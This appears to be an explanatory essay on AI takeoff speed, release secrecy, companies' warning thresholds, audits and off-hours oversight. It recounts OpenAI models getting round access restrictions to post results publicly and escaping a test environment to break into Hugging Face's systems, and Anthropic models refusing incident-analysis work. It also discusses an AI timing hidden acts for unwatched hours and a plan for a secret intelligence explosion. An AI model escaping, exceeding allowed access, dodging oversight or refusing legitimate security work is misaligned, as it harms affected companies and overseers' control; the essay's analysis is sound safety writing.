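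OpenAI got its October results with an unreleased model, which *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links to the company's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI had also been giving its models such problems for some time. In early August, 新智元's *OpenAI公开62页核心手稿！AI连破十大「菲尔兹奖级」难题* (2026) reported ten major results from the company's next main model. According to a rumour repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a mathematicians' social network, OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get those ten, a success rate of 2%. In October the model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000, or 9%. If a model that had been in use for a year could already have done this, and nobody had thought to ask until October, that would have been a true discontinuity and a reason to wonder what else current models can do.

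Those percentages are a poor measure of progress because the problems were different, and OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate on another set in between. But the sequence looks like a new model improving and needing less computing over a couple of months. Leech and colleagues note that three hours of computing per result rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

The papers that Aaronson (2026) links to in *The Mathocalypse* weren't all written on one day; they are dated from 23 September to 5 October. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had been trying to prove it for as long as they had known each other. The proof came overnight for her, although OpenAI had been accumulating proofs for about two weeks.

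A fairer test of whether the ability already existed unnoticed would be to give the same prompts to models that were already public. Outsiders can do this for only ten of the proofs, because OpenAI didn't publish the prompts for the rest. If the older models mostly fail, the advance was new, but if they succeed with a little more computing power, some of the ability had been available for months.

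The October results do show how quickly a company can use a new ability. If three hours of computing took three hours of real time, OpenAI could have run all 4,000 attempts at once in a single evening. At the estimated prices, and if failures cost as much as successes, this would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At least one of the biggest results, about the Riemann zeta function, used a different procedure and probably much more computing. Reading the proofs takes longer, and the day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet.

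### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If new abilities appeared without warning as models grew, any training run might end with an unpleasant surprise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, reports something like this. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did much better, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller versions' scores. The paper lists dozens of such tasks.

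In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets credit for the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
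|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has many steps and the test gives no partial credit, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 70% on each step seems to learn nothing, while one that goes from 80% to 99% seems to master the task abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right, and the curve became smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests involved just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. By choosing a harsh enough scoring method, the researchers also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly.

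Later work partly supported the original finding. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until they predict text well enough, and then improve. This pattern held even with scores that give partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models specifically on a task and measured how this made the ability appear in weaker models. From this they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

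A jump can be harmful even when Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation applies. Someone who needs to get ten steps right to break into a computer gains very little from a model that gets eight right, and a great deal from one that gets all ten. The practical change can therefore be abrupt even though the model's skill improved steadily. But people have a chance to see the change coming if they measure the individual steps and know which tasks to worry about.

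Choosing what to measure is harder for AI capability in general. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale exists on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, so whether a model is a "big leap" depends on the test. For example, pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 and would have seemed like the leap to anyone who followed only the loss, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scored 149. METR also found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it had before, without a comparable acceleration in its models' capability scores.

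### The jump at Mythos Preview

The largest recent jump on a general measure came in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on the company's index than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Todd estimates that this was roughly six months of progress in two months. Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It withheld the details, but if the claim is correct, Mythos Preview is an example of a jump without self-improvement.

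Whether the jump broke the trend depended on which model one chose as the turning point. When Anthropic let the trend change at Opus 4.5, progress afterwards was 1.86 times as fast as before. When it moved the change to Opus 4.6, one model later, the factor was 4.28. Mythos Preview largely determined both numbers because so few models came after the break. Todd also reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's own index, although one of his readers pointed out that these estimates were only Anthropic's scores converted to a different scale.

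At the time, Todd thought either a fluke or extra training compute best explained the jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, which was far above the old trend line, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quoted the company's finding that Opus 4.7 was about one point above that line, well within the margin of error.

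Figures that Anthropic released in December make it less likely that Mythos was a fluke. By September, Opus 5.5 had reached 177.4 on the index, higher than Fable 5.1, an August model built on a larger base, so the Opus line did not continue at the slower pace. 机器之心 also lists three unreleased models, which scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. That is a gain of 10.5 points in three months, compared with the old pace of around fifteen points a year. Three models can't establish a trend by themselves, but Anthropic's later models have not fallen back towards the old pace, as they should have if Mythos had been a one-off.

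The size of the jump also matters to whether superintelligence could arrive overnight. Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months, which put it about four months ahead of the earlier trend. The public learned of the model in one announcement, but the company had been training and testing it for some time before that.

### Jumps in other technologies

A few months' lead is tiny compared with the jumps that the research group AI Impacts looked for in the history of technology. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020) describes the group's search through 37 trends, such as the size of ships, the speed of messages and the power of explosives. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and ignored any below ten years. Ten events brought at least a century's progress at once on some measure. They included the first nuclear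 weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, a superconducting material and the George Washington Bridge.

The list proves that large discontinuities happen, but it can't tell us how often, because AI Impacts concentrated on trends where someone already suspected a jump. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also suits AI badly. A ten-year jump at the old rate would be about 150 points on Anthropic's index, more than the distance between GPT-4o and Anthropic's best unreleased model.

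Several of the jumps were also easy to see coming. The steamship *Great Eastern*, another of the ten, was far larger than any ship before it. Its builders spent about four years constructing it beside the Thames in London, and crowds came to watch them try to launch it. People living nearby in 1858 could have foreseen the jump, even though a chart of earlier ship sizes would not have suggested it. The atomic bomb was harder to foresee because the government kept the work secret. Both took years to build, so neither is an example of a century's worth of progress made overnight.

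### A new kind of AI from a small group

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brains might inform AI safety, thinks the dangerous jump would come from a method nobody uses yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models won't lead to superintelligence, but that AI that learns more like the human brain could. People have gone from hunting to nuclear physics with essentially the same brain, so evolution can't have equipped it separately for each skill. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning method accounts for most of this ability and that researchers could find it. He also thinks a human-level system might need no more computing power than a single gaming GPU.

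Until the method works well, Byrnes expects it to look like another unimpressive research idea, worse than language models at everything customers want. He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. A team of ten could therefore need anywhere from almost no time to three years. If the team succeeded, the world would already have vast amounts of hardware to run the result. At Todd's rental price, the team could run more than 400,000 copies for one night with a million dollars, if 42,000 H100s were available to rent.

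In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made the best-known argument against a sudden jump. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Companies will use the worse one because it is already very valuable, and it will change the economy before the better one arrives. Christiano therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes more than twenty years to double, so everyone would notice a four-year doubling.

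Christiano also considered the comparison with brains, since humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees and the difference evolved in a short time. He argued that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss an easy way of making them much more useful.

The two arguments conflict mainly over whether weaker versions of the new method will be valuable. Byrnes accepts that researchers will build bad versions first, but he thinks nobody outside a small circle will care, because language models will still be better. Christiano's argument assumes that the slightly worse version will be valuable enough for companies to use widely. His argument works well against a sudden jump in language models, which companies already sell in every intermediate form, and less well against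 a jump from a method that nobody has a commercial reason to develop until it works.

Evidence about compute gives Byrnes some support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading language models and concluded that about half would have been possible with just eight H100s. But the compute required for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. Small groups also benefit from falling costs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier.

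Training a model with 10²⁶ operations is still far beyond a small group's budget, since renting 25,000 H100s for the four months it would take would cost about $140 million. To do it for $1 million, the group would need a method 140 times as efficient, which is one to two years of progress at MIRI's rate. By then the large companies would be well ahead, so a small group could surprise them only with a method they lacked. The group would also have to test that method, which could take a lot of hardware and attract attention.

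Much of Byrnes's case depends on language models reaching a limit before superintelligence. That became less certain in 2026, when the same broad approach produced ten major mathematical results in August and hundreds in October. If this approach does lead to superintelligence, the intermediate versions Christiano describes are already on sale. Byrnes could still be right that a better method exists, but companies with thousands of AI agents searching for new ideas might find it before a small group does.

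The closest precedent for what Byrnes describes is probably AlexNet, an image-recognition system that three researchers at the University of Toronto entered in a 2012 competition. They trained it in about six days on two gaming GPUs. Its error rate was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had abandoned its earlier methods. Weaker versions had come first, as Christiano would expect. Similar networks had been reading bank cheques since the 1990s, but most researchers had stopped paying attention to them. Ten years passed between AlexNet and ChatGPT, partly because companies had to build the computing clusters for such networks. A group that made a comparable discovery today would find the clusters already built.

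## What the public sees: release schedules and secrecy

People outside AI companies learn how capable AI has become mainly when a company releases a model. They can therefore see sudden jumps even when progress inside the company is perfectly steady. Suppose a company's best AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can manage doubles every four months. Employees who try each new version see an improvement of about 19% a month. If the company releases its best model every six months, the public sees no change for half a year and then gets a model that can do tasks 2.8 times as long:

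2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If the company releases and publishes nothing for a year, the public sees an eightfold gain when the next model arrives. The model before it could do one-hour tasks and the new one can do tasks that fill a working day, although employees saw only the usual monthly improvement.

The steps get much larger if research speeds up and the release dates stay the same.

| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Step with a release every six months | Step after a year without a release |
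|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| Four times as fast | 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | about 33,000 times | about a billion times |

At the pace in the bottom row, the company would have to release a model every eighteen days to keep the steps at 2.8 times. That row isn't realistic, because the measure would stop making sense long before it reached a billion.

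*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on an online forum, makes the same argument without the numbers. Its writer expects AI to become more useful fairly continuously inside companies and in jumps outside them. A commenter replied that a slow, predictable acceleration needn't feel like a jump to anyone. This is true if outsiders know the doubling time, because they can then estimate how good the next model will be. A change of pace between two releases would still surprise them.

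A company's head start also depends on how long it uses each model before releasing it. Suppose the delay is two months and releases are still six months apart. Just after a release, the company's best internal model is two months ahead of the public one, or 1.4 times as capable on this measure. Just before the next release, it is eight months ahead, or four times as capable. If the doubling time falls from four months to one, the internal model is 4 times as capable just after a release and 256 times as capable just before the next.

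### How long companies keep models to themselves

So far, the delay between training a model and releasing it has mostly been a matter of months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. If Amodei meant the first version, which came out in June 2024, the delay was two to five months. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, but said it wouldn't release a model that good at mathematics for many months.

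Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses data from METR's assessment to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on AECI, the company's capability index. That is four months of progress at the old pace of around 15 points a year, or about two months at the recent doubled pace. METR counted an internal model from when most employees could use it, so the lead would be longer if measured from when the first researchers tried it.

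Even a short lead can be valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September that before its general release, Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage." *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that productivity jumped so much that the team moved some of its plans forward by six months.

Companies sometimes tell the public about a model before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview by late February 2026, and the company announced the model in April. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed test results and disclosed that staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. Published scores can be nearly as useful as a release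 for tracking the pace of progress.

Companies may never release some models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and a co-author, predicted that companies would increasingly keep their most advanced systems to themselves, possibly for as long as they used them. It argued that AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than on sale, where competitors could use it too.

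Safety is another reason to hold a model back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources. If a company considers a model too dangerous to sell but keeps using it for research, the public could fall further behind with each generation.

### Whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could keep an entire intelligence explosion secret. It calls this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". A company might want to hide its progress from competitors who would otherwise race harder, from foreign spies, or from a government that might shut it down or nationalise it. The company would also have less reason to sell its best models once their main use was improving AI.

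Secrecy would be difficult because hundreds of employees would know, but the essay argues that AI would do most of the work. A government running a secret weapons programme might lock up its scientists, record their conversations and interrogate them regularly, which is expensive and makes them less productive. A company can do the equivalent to AI workers cheaply by storing everything they write, erasing their memories and stopping them from contacting anyone outside.

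In the essay's plan, a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. The company moves its other researchers to unrelated projects so nobody notices a wave of departures. AI monitors all the computers for attempts to contact outsiders, and the company uses it to identify the employees most likely to talk and keep them off sensitive work. The remaining staff know only what they need for their own tasks.

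This would require companies to change how they work now. Most of Anthropic's employees use its internal models well before the public does, so a company that suddenly reserved its best model for a dozen people would have to explain why. Employees also talk to journalists, as Mills's two dozen sources show. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, mentions another disclosure by the news site Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic.

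But the number of people who need to know could fall. According to Liberty, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. People still directed that work. The essay's plan becomes practical only if a few people can direct nearly all of it.

Even an employee who wanted to warn the public might not be believed. The essay points out that a post announcing the start of an intelligence explosion would look like more hype. One commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the AI doing research by itself or extensive internal correspondence. Another suggested that a company could spread false rumours of breakthroughs so that people would later ignore a true one.

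Chips and electricity are harder to hide than research results. A company that sells shares to the public has to reveal a lot about its spending, and the filings for Anthropic's planned share offering show that it urgently wanted much more computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic also spent $5 billion in a single quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing power under its long-term contracts.

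It is much harder to see what the computers are doing. A data centre running AI researchers looks the same from a satellite as one answering customers' questions, and a company would have built most of its data centres before an intelligence explosion began. The essay's guess for the cost of the whole project is $10 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic's public commitments are about nine times the top of that range, so a company of its size could divert some of the chips it had openly bought for other purposes and wouldn't need to buy any in secret.

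In principle, outsiders could compare a company's total computing power with the amount it needs to serve its customers. But they would have to know how much computing each model uses, which companies rarely publish. A secretive company could also mislead them by selling models that need unusually little computing to run. Financial reports also arrive late. Anthropic published its third-quarter figures on 2 November, four months after the quarter began. An intelligence explosion that took three months could be over before the first figures covering it came out.

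Chips, power and filings can show which companies have the means for an intelligence explosion, but only a leak or an inspection would probably show that one had started. Outsiders could be surprised even without complete secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-offering document as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan. If he is right, the plan is public, and the main thing hidden from outsiders is the company's progress.

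### Whether companies' warning thresholds work in time

Outsiders would depend less on leaks if companies warned the public themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The current version took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it through dramatic acceleration, which the policy defines as making two years' worth of progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen also counts.

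Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn. In its first share-offering document, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's published findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

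The announcement was easy to miss. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. One day before the determination, the company had published a document saying it didn't think its new model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future progress. But someone who read only the document about the model could easily have concluded that the threshold had not been met.

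Anthropic's models may also have crossed the threshold months earlier. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July, including some it hadn't released. The public version put the speed-up from AI below double, but according to Brinsa, the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not.

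If the July models had crossed it, nearly four months passed before Anthropic told investors. The growth model for self-improving AI gives a rough idea of how much such a delay would matter. Whenever the model leads to an explosion, the pace of progress doubles exactly halfway to the point where it becomes infinite. If that doubling takes a year, one year remains. A company that needs four months to recognise the doubling uses up a third of that remaining year, and progress is by then three times as fast as at the start.

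The model is only an illustration, because it assumes that AI does all the research from the start. It suggests that a threshold of double the old pace can give useful notice of a takeoff lasting a year or two, even if the company is slow to recognise it. In a twelve-hour takeoff, the same threshold would give six hours' notice, and no company measures its rate of progress that quickly.

METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In its review of the report from February 2026, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the company's evidence didn't show this and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. One problem was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research, which is what METR found in October.

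Meeting the threshold also doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and models. It also plans more ambitious security research and alignment testing. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

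Other companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the document accompanying Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's two warning levels for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report reaching either level by late 2027. A year without such a report would be only weak evidence that nothing was happening at Google, since even a company that was looking for acceleration internally has admitted to recognising it late.

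### Giving outsiders a view

Independent auditors could check such judgements if companies let them see enough. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which an outsider with only the finished product could not have done.

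Other reviews have been much more limited. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report and relies only on Anthropic's internal version of that part. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. For the longer assessment of acceleration, METR saw far more but had to leave out most of its best evidence.

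So an auditor with better access may end up with less to publish. Withholding technical details from competitors is reasonable, but an auditor could give those details to a regulator and still publish a clear conclusion about whether progress was speeding up. The auditor would need to be able to stay long enough to notice a change. A yearly assessment would have the same weakness as a yearly model release.

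Some governments already require companies to report on internal models. California's law, SB 53, makes developers assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model, including in the development of other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal deployment developers must disclose. A company could comply and still leave out the numbers that would reveal an acceleration.

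The law is also unclear about when internal use counts as deployment. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU and found that "deploy" could in most cases include use inside a company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns, however, that a company might avoid its obligations by calling a system in daily use "research", and that regulators can't tell which internal systems exist unless they already have the power to find out.

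Charnock and colleagues suggest more specific disclosures. A company would report its internal models' scores on a few tests of research skill, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It would also report how it splits the computing power for its own use of AI between these models and its public ones. Outsiders still wouldn't know how much of a data centre serves customers. Charnock and colleagues would send the more sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties, partly because news of a large shift towards internal research could push competitors to do the same.

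They propose reporting new test scores with every major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner. The 90-day limit becomes less useful as progress speeds up. In the release example, capability grows 1.7-fold in 90 days at the original pace, but about eightfold if it doubles every month. A quarterly summary like California's would have the same problem, so reports triggered by a change in capability are safer than reports on fixed dates.

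Another approach is to make companies release the models they use. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that the model be public for at least 90 days of that time. Brinton would let companies use only released models for internal research. Patel's and Brinton's rules would both let outsiders test the AI that was building the next generation.

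Both proposals become difficult when a model is too dangerous to release. The company would then have to either stop using the model for research, which Brinton thinks the company should do anyway, or release a model that could help criminals break into computers. Companies might also dispute whether a slightly altered version of a public model counted as new. An auditor would still have to check what models the companies were running.

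On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are voluntary, and the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. A company could also meet the December deadline without letting its auditor see its best internal model.

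## Nights, weekends and holidays: who is watching and how fast they can act

Even people with full access to a company's best models don't watch them all the time. An office open from nine to six, Monday to Friday, is staffed for 45 of the week's 168 hours and empty for the other 123, or 73% of the time. Three separate arguments for expecting trouble to come while few people are at work rest on chance, on how companies schedule their computing, and on what an AI might choose to do.

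If something important is equally likely to begin at any moment, it will probably begin when the office is empty. This applies to any kind of event, so it gives no special reason to connect AI with the night. AI companies' offices are also empty less often than this reasoning implies. Wired reported in June 2025 that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week. A company with offices in San Francisco, London and Tokyo can have somebody at a desk at every hour from Monday morning in Tokyo to Friday evening in San Francisco. If staff in each office can see and stop the same systems, this leaves one gap of 47 hours in summer, or 28% of the week.

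The scheduling argument is that people deliberately leave long jobs to run while they are away, as the engineers do with Sable's sixteen-hour run. Real researchers do this too. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a small program in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if it helped, and starts again. Karpathy designed it to run overnight, so that a researcher could wake up to about a hundred finished experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. These examples show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. The argument is also limited because a job that lasts a week runs during working hours too.

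The third argument is that an AI that wanted to go unnoticed would have a reason to act when few people were watching. It would need something to hide, a rough idea of when people were away, and the ability to wait. If it had all three, far more than 73% of such acts might happen out of hours. People already try to take advantage of quiet periods at AI companies. Wired reported that when OpenAI largely closed for a week in the summer of 2025 to let its staff rest, one of its research leaders warned them that Meta knew about the break and would use it to press them into quick decisions about job offers.

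### What fits into an empty office

Staff can miss an entire event while they are away only if it is shorter than their absence. If they work a 45-hour week, the office is empty for 15 hours on a weeknight and 63 hours over a weekend. The table gives the chance that an event starting at a random moment is over before anyone comes in.

| Length of the event | Chance that it happens entirely out of hours |
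|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 8 hours | 49% |
| 12 hours | 38% |
| 24 hours | 23% |
| 48 hours | 9% |
| 63 hours or more | 0% |

A takeoff of a hundred hours, the longest that Vinge would have called hard, is too long to fit into even a three-day weekend, which lasts 87 hours. It would fit into an American Thanksgiving break, which can run for 111 hours from Wednesday evening to Monday morning. A company that closed on the evening of 24 December 2026 and reopened on Monday 4 January would be empty for 255 hours, or more than ten days.

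A takeoff of three months includes about 65 working days, so it couldn't all happen while the office was empty, but part of the ending could. In the earlier example, software becomes 1,024 times as efficient over ten months. If the last 63 hours fell on a weekend, staff would return on Monday to software about 60% more efficient than on Friday evening. If the last 255 hours fell in that Christmas closure, they would return to software more than four times as efficient. But they would have seen more than nine months of acceleration before the holiday, which is plenty of warning not to leave.

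Even during a long takeoff, a single dangerous act may take only an hour. In a harmless example, OpenAI told a model to post the results of an experiment only in the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour getting round the restrictions on its access to the outside world, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition credited the model's method. This could have happened on any working day, since staff can be away for an hour at lunch. If the model had published something dangerous, removing it quickly wouldn't have been enough.

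A ten-month takeoff includes more than forty weekends and about 170 weeknights. In a takeoff that long, the worry about empty offices is that something brief and irreversible could happen while few people are watching, since a single hour could be enough to do lasting harm. Whether anyone can prevent this depends on how quickly people can notice, understand, decide and act, and on which of these four stages takes the longest.

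### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later published a detailed chronology that shows how long each step took.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Saturday | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff examine it and let the test continue |
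| 5 July | Sunday | A second alert follows an outage. Staff take the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Tuesday | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Saturday to Monday | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Thursday | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | Sunday | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Monday | OpenAI realises that its models were probably responsible |

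At first sight, these dates strongly support the worry about weekends, and even more so when OpenAI's chronology is converted from universal time to San Francisco time. In San Francisco time, the listed steps inside Hugging Face's systems began at about half past nine on Friday evening and ended shortly before six on Sunday evening. They would have fitted into an ordinary weekend with more than eighteen hours to spare.

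But OpenAI also missed a lot on working days. The models had unauthorised internet access from late on Tuesday 7 July, and three full working days passed before the intrusion began. Another five working days passed between the intrusion and the alert on 19 July. On Friday 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. It didn't yet know that its own models had been involved.

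Staff were also on call on the first Saturday, 27 June. They traced the suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that another team at the company had seen models reach the internet without permission a month earlier. OpenAI adds that in early July its incident-response leaders still didn't appreciate the significance of what the models had been doing. So OpenAI noticed the early signs but misjudged what they meant and how to respond. The decision to resume testing also took effect on a Tuesday.

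Having fewer staff at work on weekends may still have made things worse. A weekday team on 27 June might have included someone who knew about the earlier signs. On 19 July, the alert came at 5:03 on Sunday morning in San Francisco, and staff began stopping the tests at 10:37, more than five and a half hours later. The models gained further access to OpenAI's own systems during those hours, and a full office might well have stopped them sooner. But OpenAI lost much more time to misjudgement and poor communication. By 19 July, 22 days had passed since the alert of 27 June, and roughly eight weeks since the first signs in May.

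Understanding such an event is slow, even for the people working on it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which led nowhere. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person more than seven forty-hour weeks. Hugging Face used AI to help, but Anthropic's models refused much of the work because of their safety rules, and the staff had to switch to an open Chinese model.

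OpenAI also took time to act. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after realising what had happened. The ability to shut models down is less useful if the company doesn't have a complete list of what is running.

### Ransomware, hospitals and a stock market crash

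Ransomware attacks are a good test of the argument from choice, because the criminals who lock a victim's files and demand money can decide when to do it. In *They Come in the Night* (2020), the security company FireEye Mandiant found that 76% of the attacks it had reviewed started outside working hours, which it defined as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. But 70% of the week falls outside those hours, so attacks at random times would have produced nearly the same figure. Weekday evenings and nights had 49% of the attacks and make up 42% of the week, while weekends had 27% and make up 29%, so the attackers seem to have had a mild preference for weeknights and none for weekends.

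Other evidence suggests that attackers have a stronger preference for off-hours. Sophos, another security company, reported in 2025 that 83% of the attacks in its recent cases came outside business hours. *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends*, a 2021 warning from the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists major attacks just before or during the Mother's Day, Memorial Day and Independence Day weekends. But people are more likely to remember an attack that ruined a holiday, so three famous cases can't show how often attackers choose holidays.

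Mandiant also found that in 75% of cases, at least three days passed between the first sign of the intruders and the moment they locked the files. Any three days in an ordinary week include some working hours, so the victims' staff usually had a chance to catch the intruders during the workday, even if the files were locked at night.

Hospitals show why we should be careful about blaming staffing when something goes wrong at a weekend. *Increased mortality associated with weekend hospital admission* (Freemantle and colleagues, 2015) found that patients admitted to English hospitals on a Saturday were 10% more likely to die within thirty days than those admitted on a Wednesday, and those admitted on a Sunday were 15% more likely. *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England* (Aldridge and colleagues, 2016) tested whether thin staffing explained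 the difference. Emergency patients got about half as much specialist time on a Sunday as on a Wednesday, but the hospitals with the biggest weekend shortage of specialists did not have a bigger weekend rise in deaths. One likely reason for the higher weekend death rate is that people who go to hospital at a weekend are, on average, more seriously ill.

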